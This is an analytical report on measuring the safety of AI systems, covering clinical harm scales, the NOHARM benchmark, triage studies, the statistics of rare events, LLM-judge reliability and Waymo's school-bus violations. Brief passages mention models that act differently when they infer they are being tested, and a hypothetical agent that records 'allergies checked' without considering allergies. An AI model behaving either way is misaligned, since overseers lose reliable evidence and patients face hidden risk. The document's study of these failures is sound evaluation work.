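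| Severe | Life-saving or other major intervention, shortened life expectancy, or major long-term harm | Injury that interferes significantly with function or quality of life |
| Death | The incident probably caused the death or brought it forward | The patient was dead at the time of assessment |

Different scales can grade the same event differently. If a wrong dose keeps a patient in hospital for one extra night and has no other effect, the harm is moderate on the WHO scale but mild on the AHRQ scale. Two hospitals' moderate harms can therefore be compared only if both use the same scale.

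WHO's classes also cover only physical outcomes. After reviewing 21 ways of grading harm in primary care, Cooper and colleagues wrote a version that adds psychological harm and a separate class for errors caught in time. In their example, a receptionist issued a prescription for two tablets a day instead of one, and the pharmacist noticed because he knew the patient. This class would suit the errors that physicians catch in Utah's prescription pilot.

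US hospitals can grade medication errors with a nine-category index from NCC MERP (2022), a national council on preventing such errors. Category A is a situation that could lead to an error. In B an error occurs but does not reach the patient, in C it reaches the patient but causes no harm, and in D the patient needs monitoring or treatment to rule out or prevent harm. Categories E to H cover increasingly serious harm, and I is death.

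In the invented example, an agent renewed sumatriptan for a man who had had a heart attack. That error is in category B if the pharmacist refuses to dispense the drug, C if the man takes it without ill effect, and F if it puts him in hospital for a few days. The agent also failed to tell a clinician about his chest pain. The index treats every error of omission as one that reaches the patient, which makes sense here because a missing referral, unlike a wrong prescription, never goes to someone who could catch the error.

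People often disagree about how to apply these scales. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys in which hospital safety managers graded nine invented events. For three of the events, fewer than 60% chose the same grade. Agreement is commonly measured with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.51 for one version of the scale and 0.47 for the next. Managers using the newer version had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* reports a kappa of only 0.21 among Korean nurses.

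### How NOHARM was built

A recommendation's potential harm is the harm that could result if a clinician followed it exactly and did nothing else. Actual harm should be lower, because clinicians catch some errors and some of the errors they miss don't harm the patient.

The most detailed test of potential harm is NOHARM, which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced in *First, do NOHARM*. They published the first version in December 2025 and a heavily revised one in mid-2026. Both versions use 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, based on real electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question about a patient. Some details were changed to protect patients' identities.

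Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for every case, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. After the team merged similar proposals, 4,249 actions remained. Three doctors from a panel of 29 rated each action independently, giving 12,747 ratings.

The rating scale runs from 1 to 9 and combines WHO's severity definitions with an older method for judging whether an action's benefits outweigh its harms. A score of 7 to 9 means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. The harm from leaving it out is mild at 7, moderate at 8 and severe at 9. A score of 1 to 3 means the doctor should not take the action, so recommending it is an error of commission, and 1 is the most severe. A score of 4 to 6 means the choice is uncertain, and neither option counts as a harmful error.

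For actions that the panel considered appropriate or inappropriate, the three doctors' scores fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. This is good evidence that they agreed on what to do but weaker evidence that they agreed on severity, because scores of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. Wu and colleagues deal with this by calling an error severe only if all three doctors did. Otherwise they lower it by one class, so some errors that two of the three doctors considered severe count as moderate.

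Percent agreement can also be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the others. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners agreed 92.9% of the time on whether a case involved avoidable harm, but kappa was only 0.12.

### Scoring one answer

An LLM judge picks out the actions recommended in an answer and matches them to the rated list, and a second model checks the matches. Its decisions agreed with those of three physicians with a kappa of 0.80, about the same as the physicians' agreement with one another (0.78).

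The latest version gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. The example below is a case of simple urinary tract infection. The ratings are invented, and all three doctors agree on them.

| Action | Rating | In the answer? | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a standard antibiotic | 9 | Yes | None | 24 |
| Order a urine test | 8 | Yes | None | 8 |
| Explain which symptoms need urgent care | 8 | No | Moderate omission | 8 |
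| Order a CT scan | 3 | Yes | Mild commission | 1 |
| Prescribe an opioid | 2 | No | None | 8 |

The answer's precision (how much of what it recommends is appropriate) and recall (how much of what is appropriate it recommends) are both counted by weight:

precision = (24 + 8) ÷ (24 + 8 + 1) = 0.97

recall = (24 + 8) ÷ (24 + 8 + 8) = 0.80

The main score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower one:

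F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.88

If the answer had explained the warning symptoms but omitted the antibiotic, its recall would have been 0.40 and its F1 score 0.56. The number of errors would be the same, but an untreated infection could do far more damage than a missing explanation.

### Severe errors are mostly omissions

The main results of the 2026 version cover 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the answers could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, so a reviewer who looked only for dangerous advice would have missed most of them.

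Some of these omissions may be less serious than they look. Many involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues also found that their judge was very strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it but did not state it. The 24.6% therefore describes what could happen if a doctor treated the worst system's answers as complete, not how many patients would be severely harmed.

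Another limitation is that the cases are mostly puzzling outpatient problems of low urgency, so they can't show how the same systems would perform in an intensive care unit. The answers also got worse when physicians changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as adding an irrelevant condition to the patient's history. The systems might therefore make more errors in a hospital whose notes contain many such details than they did on the main cases.

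The team also scored an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. In the 2026 version, it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested. This shows that a system cannot be safe just by making no recommendations. Doing better than this adviser is a low standard, though, because a patient without access to the AI would normally still have a doctor.

### Counting errors and counting cases

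In the December 2025 version, recommending nothing led to 29 severe errors per 100 cases. The worst models made more than that, but recommending nothing produced at least one severe error in more cases than any model did, because the models' errors were concentrated in fewer cases. For example, ten patients with three severe errors each make 30 errors but only ten dangerous cases. Recommending nothing already includes every possible omission, so the models with more than 29 severe errors per 100 cases must also have recommended harmful actions.

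The 29 errors cannot be combined with the newer version's 37%, since 29 errors cannot affect 37 cases. The scoring evidently changed between the two versions, so their other rates aren't directly comparable either.

The December version also reports a number needed to harm, which is the average number of cases a system handles for each case with a potentially severe error, so higher is better. It is 1 divided by the share of cases with such an error. Applying this formula to the 2026 rates gives about 34 for the safest system, 4 for the least safe and 2.7 for doing nothing. Drug trials use the same term for the number of patients treated for each additional person harmed, compared with a control group. NOHARM's number does not subtract the rate of harm in a control group, so a value of 4 does not mean that the AI itself injures one patient in four.

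In the December version, scores on general AI and medical knowledge tests correlated only modestly with safety, at 0.61 to 0.64. Squaring these correlations shows that each test accounts for about 37% to 41% of the variation in safety between models. A hospital could use such a test to rule out weak models, but not to choose the safest of the strong ones.

Safety was highest at intermediate levels of what Wu and colleagues call restraint, which is similar to precision. More restrained models give less bad advice but leave out more necessary actions. The best level may differ between models. When the team used prompts to make models less restrained, GPT-5 became safer and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less safe. A rule such as "recommend only what you are certain of" could therefore reduce errors of commission but still put more patients at risk.

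### A trial with 101 physicians

For the 2026 version, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. In random order, they handled two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The plans scored higher on average in both conditions that allowed AI.

The gap was larger between physicians who used AI and those who did not, but this is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more thorough anyway.

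Physicians with AI help scored lower than the leading models did alone. They averaged only 1.8 exchanges with the AI per case and often left out its good suggestions. According to the team's analysis, adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' own plans would have produced better scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved. The physicians and the model seem to have made different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both.

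The scoring may put physicians at a disadvantage, however. Language models proposed the actions on the list, so a sensible action that only a physician would think of could receive no credit. The score also rewards detailed answers, and a busy doctor may not write down advice she would routinely give in person. The trial is good evidence that AI helps generalists write more complete plans by specialists' standards, but it did not measure whether patients did better.

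### Missed emergencies

Failing to tell someone that they need emergency care can be worse than almost any other omission in medicine. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is. In early 2026, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, for under-triage. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes 60 written scenarios, each presented in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether somebody played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided how urgent each scenario was.

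ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. When somebody in a scenario minimised the symptoms, the advice shifted strongly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7), according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the service also told 64% of patients who only needed to rest at home to do more, such as make a doctor's appointment.

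OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and was misleading about real-world performance. The researchers had argued that if a system fails with clear clinical information, it is unlikely to do better with a patient's incomplete account.

A partial replication supports some of OpenAI's criticism. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the 52% comes from only four of the 60 scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma cases (88%) but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases (16%), so the combined figure describes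 neither condition well.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of these four scenarios to six other models and changed how the models had to answer. The emergency under-triage rate was 17% with the original instructions, which required the models to choose one of four letters and banned clarifying questions. When the team rewrote the scenarios in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

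All the free-text answers scored as under-triage advised same-day care. The judges placed them in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours, one level below going to the emergency department immediately. Many also advised going there if a test result was high or symptoms returned. In a real conversation, the patient could report the result and get firmer advice.

The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so it does not show that the service is safe. Neither study tested a full conversation, so OpenAI's suggestion that real use is safer remains unproven. The asthma result should be tested with more cases, especially since, in every format, all six models also under-triaged the asthma patient whose scenario contained no measurements. But a physician who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma cases needed emergency care. The 52% figure is useful as a sign of where to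 look for danger, but it is a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies.

A warning that the system was unsure could make a missed emergency less dangerous. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged. But 95.6% of all their confidence ratings were high, which made the ratings almost useless as a warning. Newer models show signs of improvement. In *ELICITED* (2026), a triage test based on patient records, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency.

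### Can small gains offset a grave error?

Like the severity weights for customer-service agents, NOHARM's weights allow this. Under the current ones, fixing 25 mild omissions outweighs introducing a severe one.

NOHARM's change of weights between versions could also reverse the order of two answers. Suppose neither answer contains bad advice, but the first has one omission that could cause severe harm and the second has four that could each cause moderate harm. With the 2026 weights, the omissions add up to 24 for the first answer and 32 for the second, so the first scores higher. With the December 2025 weights of 1, 5 and 25, the totals are 25 and 20, so the second scores higher.

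Wu and colleagues varied the weights used in their December ranking and found that the top five models changed little when the weights stayed near the chosen values. This makes the ranking more credible, but a highly ranked model can still make a rare, grave mistake.

A weighted score is useful to a health service choosing between two systems, because thousands of small harms matter as well as a few large ones. NOHARM also reports the share of cases with potential for severe harm, which cannot be lowered by reducing milder harms.

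*ELICITED* does something similar for triage without using weights. On a five-level urgency scale, it reports how often a model underestimates urgency by at least one level, at least two levels, and so on. Suppose one model underestimates urgency by one level for ten patients in 100, and another underestimates it by three levels for four in 100. The first looks worse at the one-level threshold, 10% against 4%, but at the three-level threshold its rate is zero and the second model's is 4%. The ranking of the real models tested also changed with the threshold. A hospital could set a maximum rate for the largest errors and use a weighted score only to choose among the systems that meet it.

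## How sure can one be of a measured rate?

A hospital that sets a maximum rate for severe errors needs to know whether a system stays below it. A measured rate can be misleading because the test was too short to catch a rare event, or because whoever labelled the events got some of them wrong. With self-driving vehicles, the bigger problem is usually too few events, since it is easy to tell whether an airbag deployed but deaths are very rare. In clinical tests, labelling is the bigger problem because physicians disagree about which answers are dangerous.

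### The rule of three

Suppose a clinical agent handles 250 encounters and none of them ends in severe harm. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance that one encounter passes without severe harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

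(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 encounters the limit is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, so the clinic cannot rule out severe harm to one patient in 83. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 encounters without severe harm. One event raises the limit from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, and two raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n.

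The rule assumes that somebody looked for harm in every encounter, that future patients will resemble these ones, and that the encounters are independent of one another. Tests of agents often break the last assumption. In the airline test described earlier, Rabanser and colleagues ran each of the 26 tasks five times, for 130 runs in all. For an agent with no high-severity violations in any run, the upper limit would be 2.3% if all the runs were independent. If the five runs of a task always went the same way, there would effectively be only 26 trials, and the limit would be about 11%. Agents often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on the next, so the right figure is probably between the two.

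### How many miles are enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

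The death rate has barely changed since. It was 1.19 in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA (2026), and the 2025 rate puts the requirement at about 273 million miles. The requirement grows as human drivers become safer. It would be about 303 million miles at the 0.99 estimated for the first quarter of 2026 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

Driving that far without a death shows only that a fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to measure a rate to within 20% and to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer.

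| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When they wrote, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles now exceed every figure in the table for injuries or crashes. Its measured reduction in injury crashes is also far larger than 20%, and a large difference takes fewer miles to detect. The 11 billion miles listed for deaths would still take Waymo's fleet more than 50 years at its pace of about 4 million miles a week.

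Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety", meaning that test drives could not prove safety before release. Today's mileage doesn't refute them, because Waymo collected most of it while carrying the public. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, expected this. She calculated that 10,000 cars could drive the required distance in six weeks and called widespread deployment "the true test". But passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while developers collect this evidence.

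The requirement also depends on the benchmark. The national rate counts people killed, but Waymo counts crashes involving its cars. At the Insurance Institute's human rate of about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, a fleet would need to drive three times that distance, 135 million miles, without a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 213 million miles, and two to about 283 million, regardless of who caused them. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately.

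A count of zero crashes is stronger evidence of safety when human drivers would have been expected to have more of them. In three areas, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. For each area, dividing 3 by the number of such crashes expected of human drivers gives an upper limit on Waymo's rate as a fraction of the human rate.

| Area | Waymo miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Upper limit on Waymo's rate |
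|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 30% of the human rate |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 84% of the human rate |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 158% of the human rate |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of an improvement. The Atlanta record is weaker evidence, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a clean record there about 15% of the time. Small samples can also make a fleet look worse than it is. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but warned that the sample was relatively small.

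### Does evidence carry over to new software?

Waymo's total comes from many versions of its software. If the company released a new version every month, each would drive about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on a single version's death rate would be about 17 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the national rate. No version would drive enough miles for deaths alone to show that it was safe.

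Waymo pools the miles driven by its different software releases, because splitting them would reduce statistical power. It points out that researchers studying automatic emergency braking even pool data from different manufacturers. Waymo relies on a separate safety review to decide whether a new version is ready.

Pooling is reasonable when versions behave alike, and injury crashes are frequent enough to reveal large differences between them. Over four weeks, or about 16 million miles, Waymo's cars would have about 11 injury crashes at their present rate, compared with about 60 for human drivers. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, the count would rise to about 21, which would probably be noticeable. A 20% increase would add only two crashes, too few to distinguish from chance. An update that made the cars dangerous in one rare situation might not change the count at all. The school-bus violations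 in Austin are a reason for caution, because one happened about two months after the software update meant to prevent them.

There is better evidence that Waymo's safety carries over to new places. After its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. This makes it more plausible that the cars have learned to drive safely in general, at least in avoiding common crashes.

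Clinical agents can change more abruptly, since a developer can replace the language model inside one overnight. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because reliability can decline without anyone noticing. A hospital could rerun a fixed set of cases after every update. This would show whether the agent had lost an ability the cases cover, but could easily miss a new kind of error.

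### When the judge is wrong

More data doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and breaks a rule in 1% of them. An LLM judge labels every run and is right 95% of the time, whether or not the run contains a violation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No violation | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

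The judge flags 5.9% of runs, almost six times the true rate, and 84% of its flags are false. Clean runs outnumber runs with violations by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on clean runs produces more false flags than true ones. If half of the runs contained a violation, the same judge would flag exactly half of them, and only 5% of its flags would be false. A judge that did well on a balanced test set can therefore do badly in a hospital where violations are rare.

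If the judge's error rates are known, the true rate can be worked out from the share it flags:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs that it flags. The example gives (0.059 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, which matches the true rate. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Assuming 4% when the real figure is 5% would give an estimate of 2.1%, more than double the true rate. Checking 400 clean runs by hand would hardly distinguish a 4% false-alarm rate from a 5% one, because the expected number of false alarms would be 16 at 4% and 20 at 5%.

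It is usually better to have people check a random sample of the flagged runs and another of the unflagged ones. Suppose clinicians review 200 of the 590 flagged runs and find real violations in 32, or 16%, which suggests about 94 violations among all the flagged runs. They also review 500 of the unflagged runs and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the unflagged runs, or about 56, could still contain a violation. Allowing for chance in the first sample as well, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.8%. That range is wide, but it excludes the judge's 5.9%, and the clinicians read only 700 runs to get it.

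### Do LLM judges agree with clinicians?

OpenAI's HealthBench test uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether answers to health questions meet criteria written by physicians. Physicians also graded answers so that OpenAI could compare GPT-4.1's judgments with theirs. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these 60,896 gradings from 186 physicians.

GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria that an answer met and one for criteria that it did not. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also uses macro F1 because it gives both groups equal weight. The equal weighting matters because 77% of the physicians' gradings were "met". A judge that always answered "met" would be right that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

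The model agreed with physicians in 55% to 75% of cases, the same range in which physicians agreed with one another. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases overall and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so excluding the strictest and most lenient would do little to reduce disagreement. Cases that left out relevant information had more than twice the odds of disagreement, while cases with real medical uncertainty did not have higher odds. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing more complete cases.

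On these figures, GPT-4.1 is a fair substitute for one physician. But if two physicians disagree on more than a fifth of cases, a single opinion from a physician or a model cannot establish that an agent breaks a rule 1% of the time. Agreement can be especially poor on safety. In *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and an LLM judge compared pairs of medical answers. Agreement on which answer was safer had a kappa of 0.311 between the judge and clinicians, and 0.306 among the clinicians. On the other criteria, such as clarity and clinical soundness, the judge's kappa with clinicians was between 0.574 and 0.606.

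Clear definitions can improve agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, which measures how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Most of the team worked at Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed the measure. Language models played users in 90 conversations with chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects, such as whether the chatbot recognised the risk and guided the user to human help. The worst grade was "High Potential for Harm".

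The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. GPT-4o, as judge, agreed with the clinicians' majority rating at 0.81. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a later version, reports agreement of at least 0.77 between experts and LLM judges.

These are good results, but they hide errors on the most serious harms. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges detected only 77% to 85% of what most of the clinicians rated highly harmful. The judges gave very similar ratings when they repeated the task (alpha of 0.92 to 0.98), so running the same judge again would catch few of the harms it missed.

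False alarms would also be a bigger problem in real use. When a clinician had chosen a milder grade, GPT-4o still gave the worst one in 53 of about 870 comparisons, or about 6%. Because clinicians gave the worst grade in almost a quarter of their ratings, fewer than one in five of GPT-4o's alarms were false. If only 1% of ratings in real use deserved that grade and GPT-4o made errors at similar rates, about seven in eight alarms would be false. Clinicians also rated the simulated users' way of communicating as only "somewhat realistic".

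A judge can also apply its criteria correctly and still miss an error that none of them covers. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single medical error in an otherwise unchanged answer and had a judge score both versions. On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the two versions often got the same score. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored about the same as the safe original. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of the reviews they found that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

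Adding criteria for particular kinds of error helped the judge find those errors, but someone had to think of them first. Checking each factual claim against medical sources caught some errors that the criteria missed. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers. A developer that relies on either method would still need clinicians to read a random sample of answers without a checklist.

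### Faulty answer keys

Some tests compare an agent's work with a stored answer, which may be wrong. If it is, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of the 50 airline tasks out of their τ-bench results. Those tasks had faults such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Agents were significantly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Their safety scores and the match between their confidence and their success were also better in almost every case.

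Other tests have similar problems. *SALUS* (2026) checked by hand a random sample of 200 of the 1,534 tasks in a benchmark where models turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 (34%). The benchmark's team later revised its tasks but left 47 of those 68 unchanged. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which introduces a newer test in the style of τ-bench, reviewed all 580 of the test's tasks before release and corrected 101.

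Tests designed to measure harm to patients could contain as many errors as these two benchmarks, which were designed for other purposes. If a third of a test's reference answers are wrong, a measured violation rate of 1% is a very unreliable estimate of the true rate. It is feasible to review a few hundred tasks by hand, and before relying on a score, a hospital should ask whether anyone has reviewed them all.

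Even a test with perfect labels may not predict how an agent will behave in use. Recent models often infer that they are probably being tested and may then behave differently. A low violation rate in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence about real patients and roads than one would expect from its sample size.

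## Do fewer violations mean less harm?

Even an accurate violation rate is a poor guide to safety if violations don't correlate with harm. Waymo's cars have received more than 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco, but avoiding every future ticket would make hardly anyone safer. Passing a stopped school bus is a more plausible warning sign, because the rule against it is meant to protect children crossing the road.

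A violation or other surrogate event can stand in for harm only if it meets three conditions. It has to happen before the harm, so that it can serve as a warning. It has to be more common where more people get hurt. It also has to fall when the harm falls, which is the hardest condition to check because a developer can often lower the count without making anyone safer. For example, a company could reduce hard stops by programming its cars to brake later and more gently, but the cars would then hit more people. In Santa Monica, hard braking reduced the speed at which the Waymo car struck the girl.

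### Hard braking and crashes

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google Research, tested whether roads with more hard braking also have more crashes. They studied about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,500 in Virginia, using ten years of police-reported crashes from each state. The braking data came from cars connected to Android Auto, Google's in-car phone system. Braking counted as hard if the car slowed more sharply than a set threshold. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many stretches of road as reported crashes did, which is why researchers would like to use it.

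The team fitted a negative binomial model, a standard method for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. In simplified form:

expected crashes = traffic × length × years × exp(β₀ + β₁ × log of braking rate + other terms)

The other terms include road type, number of lanes and whether there is a ramp. The coefficient β₁ measures how strongly braking is associated with crashes after controlling for these terms. It was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, both statistically significant. The table shows the crash rates these coefficients imply, assuming that the model uses natural logarithms.

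| Braking rate, compared with an otherwise similar road | Extra crashes in Virginia | Extra crashes in California |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 17% | 1% |
| 10 times as high | 70% | 5% |
| 70 times as high | 166% | 9% |

The last row corresponds to a short stretch of US 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area where drivers joining and leaving the freeway cross paths. Hard braking there was more than 70 times as common as on the average California freeway, and police recorded more than 80 crashes in ten years. But in the California model, a ramp alone multiplies the expected crash rate by about 3.5, so the braking data add little to what a road map would show.

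The relationship can fairly be called strong in Virginia but is tiny in California, though Li, Shahane and colleagues describe it as strong in both states. With 100,000 stretches of road, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The data also can't show that braking gives advance warning of crashes, because the braking data are from September 2025 and the crashes happened in earlier years. The researchers acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits.

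The study compares places, and almost all the drivers were presumably human. It is reasonable evidence that hard-braking data can help a city find dangerous junctions, at least in Virginia, but it doesn't show that a robotaxi fleet with fewer hard stops is safer than one with more.

### Time-to-collision

Another common surrogate is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car behind another, it is:

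time-to-collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If a car travelling at 15 m/s is 20 metres behind one travelling at 5 m/s, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the time-to-collision is 2 seconds. If the rear car is no faster than the front one, there is no time-to-collision. A driver who follows 3 metres behind a truck at exactly the truck's speed therefore has no violations on this measure, even though it would be disastrous if the truck stopped suddenly.

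The same time-to-collision can also represent very different levels of danger. Suppose the front car keeps a steady speed, and the driver behind takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². She avoids a crash if the time-to-collision is longer than her reaction time plus the closing speed divided by twice her braking rate. She therefore needs about 1.4 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s and about 2.7 seconds at 20 m/s. A time-to-collision of 2 seconds is comfortable at the lower speed but means a crash at the higher one, unless she steers away or brakes harder.

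In *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues argue that moderate values, from about 1.0 to 2.5 seconds, can rank encounters by severity but cannot measure the risk of a crash. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for danger in this range, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The link between such encounters and crashes also varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design. Values close to zero are much more informative. Some researchers fit a curve to the most extreme near misses and extend it to estimate the number of collisions, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which is hard to verify.

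The paper proposes using AI to simulate near misses and learn from them. This may help, but the paper also warns that simulators under-represent dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility. The accuracy of a simulated near miss also depends on the assumptions about what the driver would have done next.

Time-to-collision is also a poor test of the school-bus rule. If a car passes a stopped bus before a child steps into the road, there is no time-to-collision to measure, so the violation is the better warning sign.

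### A surgical checklist

Hospitals have studied for longer whether following a process helps patients. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced a 19-item checklist, which had surgical teams confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies aloud. Staff completed all six safety steps that the researchers tracked in 34% of operations before the checklist and 57% after. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share who had complications fell from 11% to 7%.

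Ontario then had its hospitals adopt surgical checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before and after adoption. Hospitals reported very high use of the checklist, yet the death rate only fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

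Ontario's death rate was already lower, so there was less room for improvement, and the data don't exclude a modest benefit. The earlier study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement it found may have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching. But the simplest explanation for the difference may be that teams can complete the form without making the checks carefully.

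The same problem could arise more easily with a clinical agent than with a surgical team. The agent could write "allergies checked" in every record but never consider the allergies when prescribing. It would then follow the documentation rule 100% of the time without making its patients any safer. A better test would be to add an allergy to some of the records and see whether the prescription changes.

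### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After that, some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo found that case through its own monitoring and received no citation for it.

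The federal inquiry began on October 17, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) attributes the inquiry to media reports and estimates that 2,000 vehicles had the system. On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The company installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17.

Austin's school district was not satisfied. In a letter that NHTSA included in its file, the district said that the 19 violations it had recorded averaged 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on November 5 to reassure the district about its software updates, and in one of these a student was still in the road. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have had the correction, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until November 17.

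Waymo announced a software recall on December 5 to stop its vehicles from illegally passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to. The formal filing of December 10 covered 3,067 vehicles. It listed 12 related citations and no collisions.

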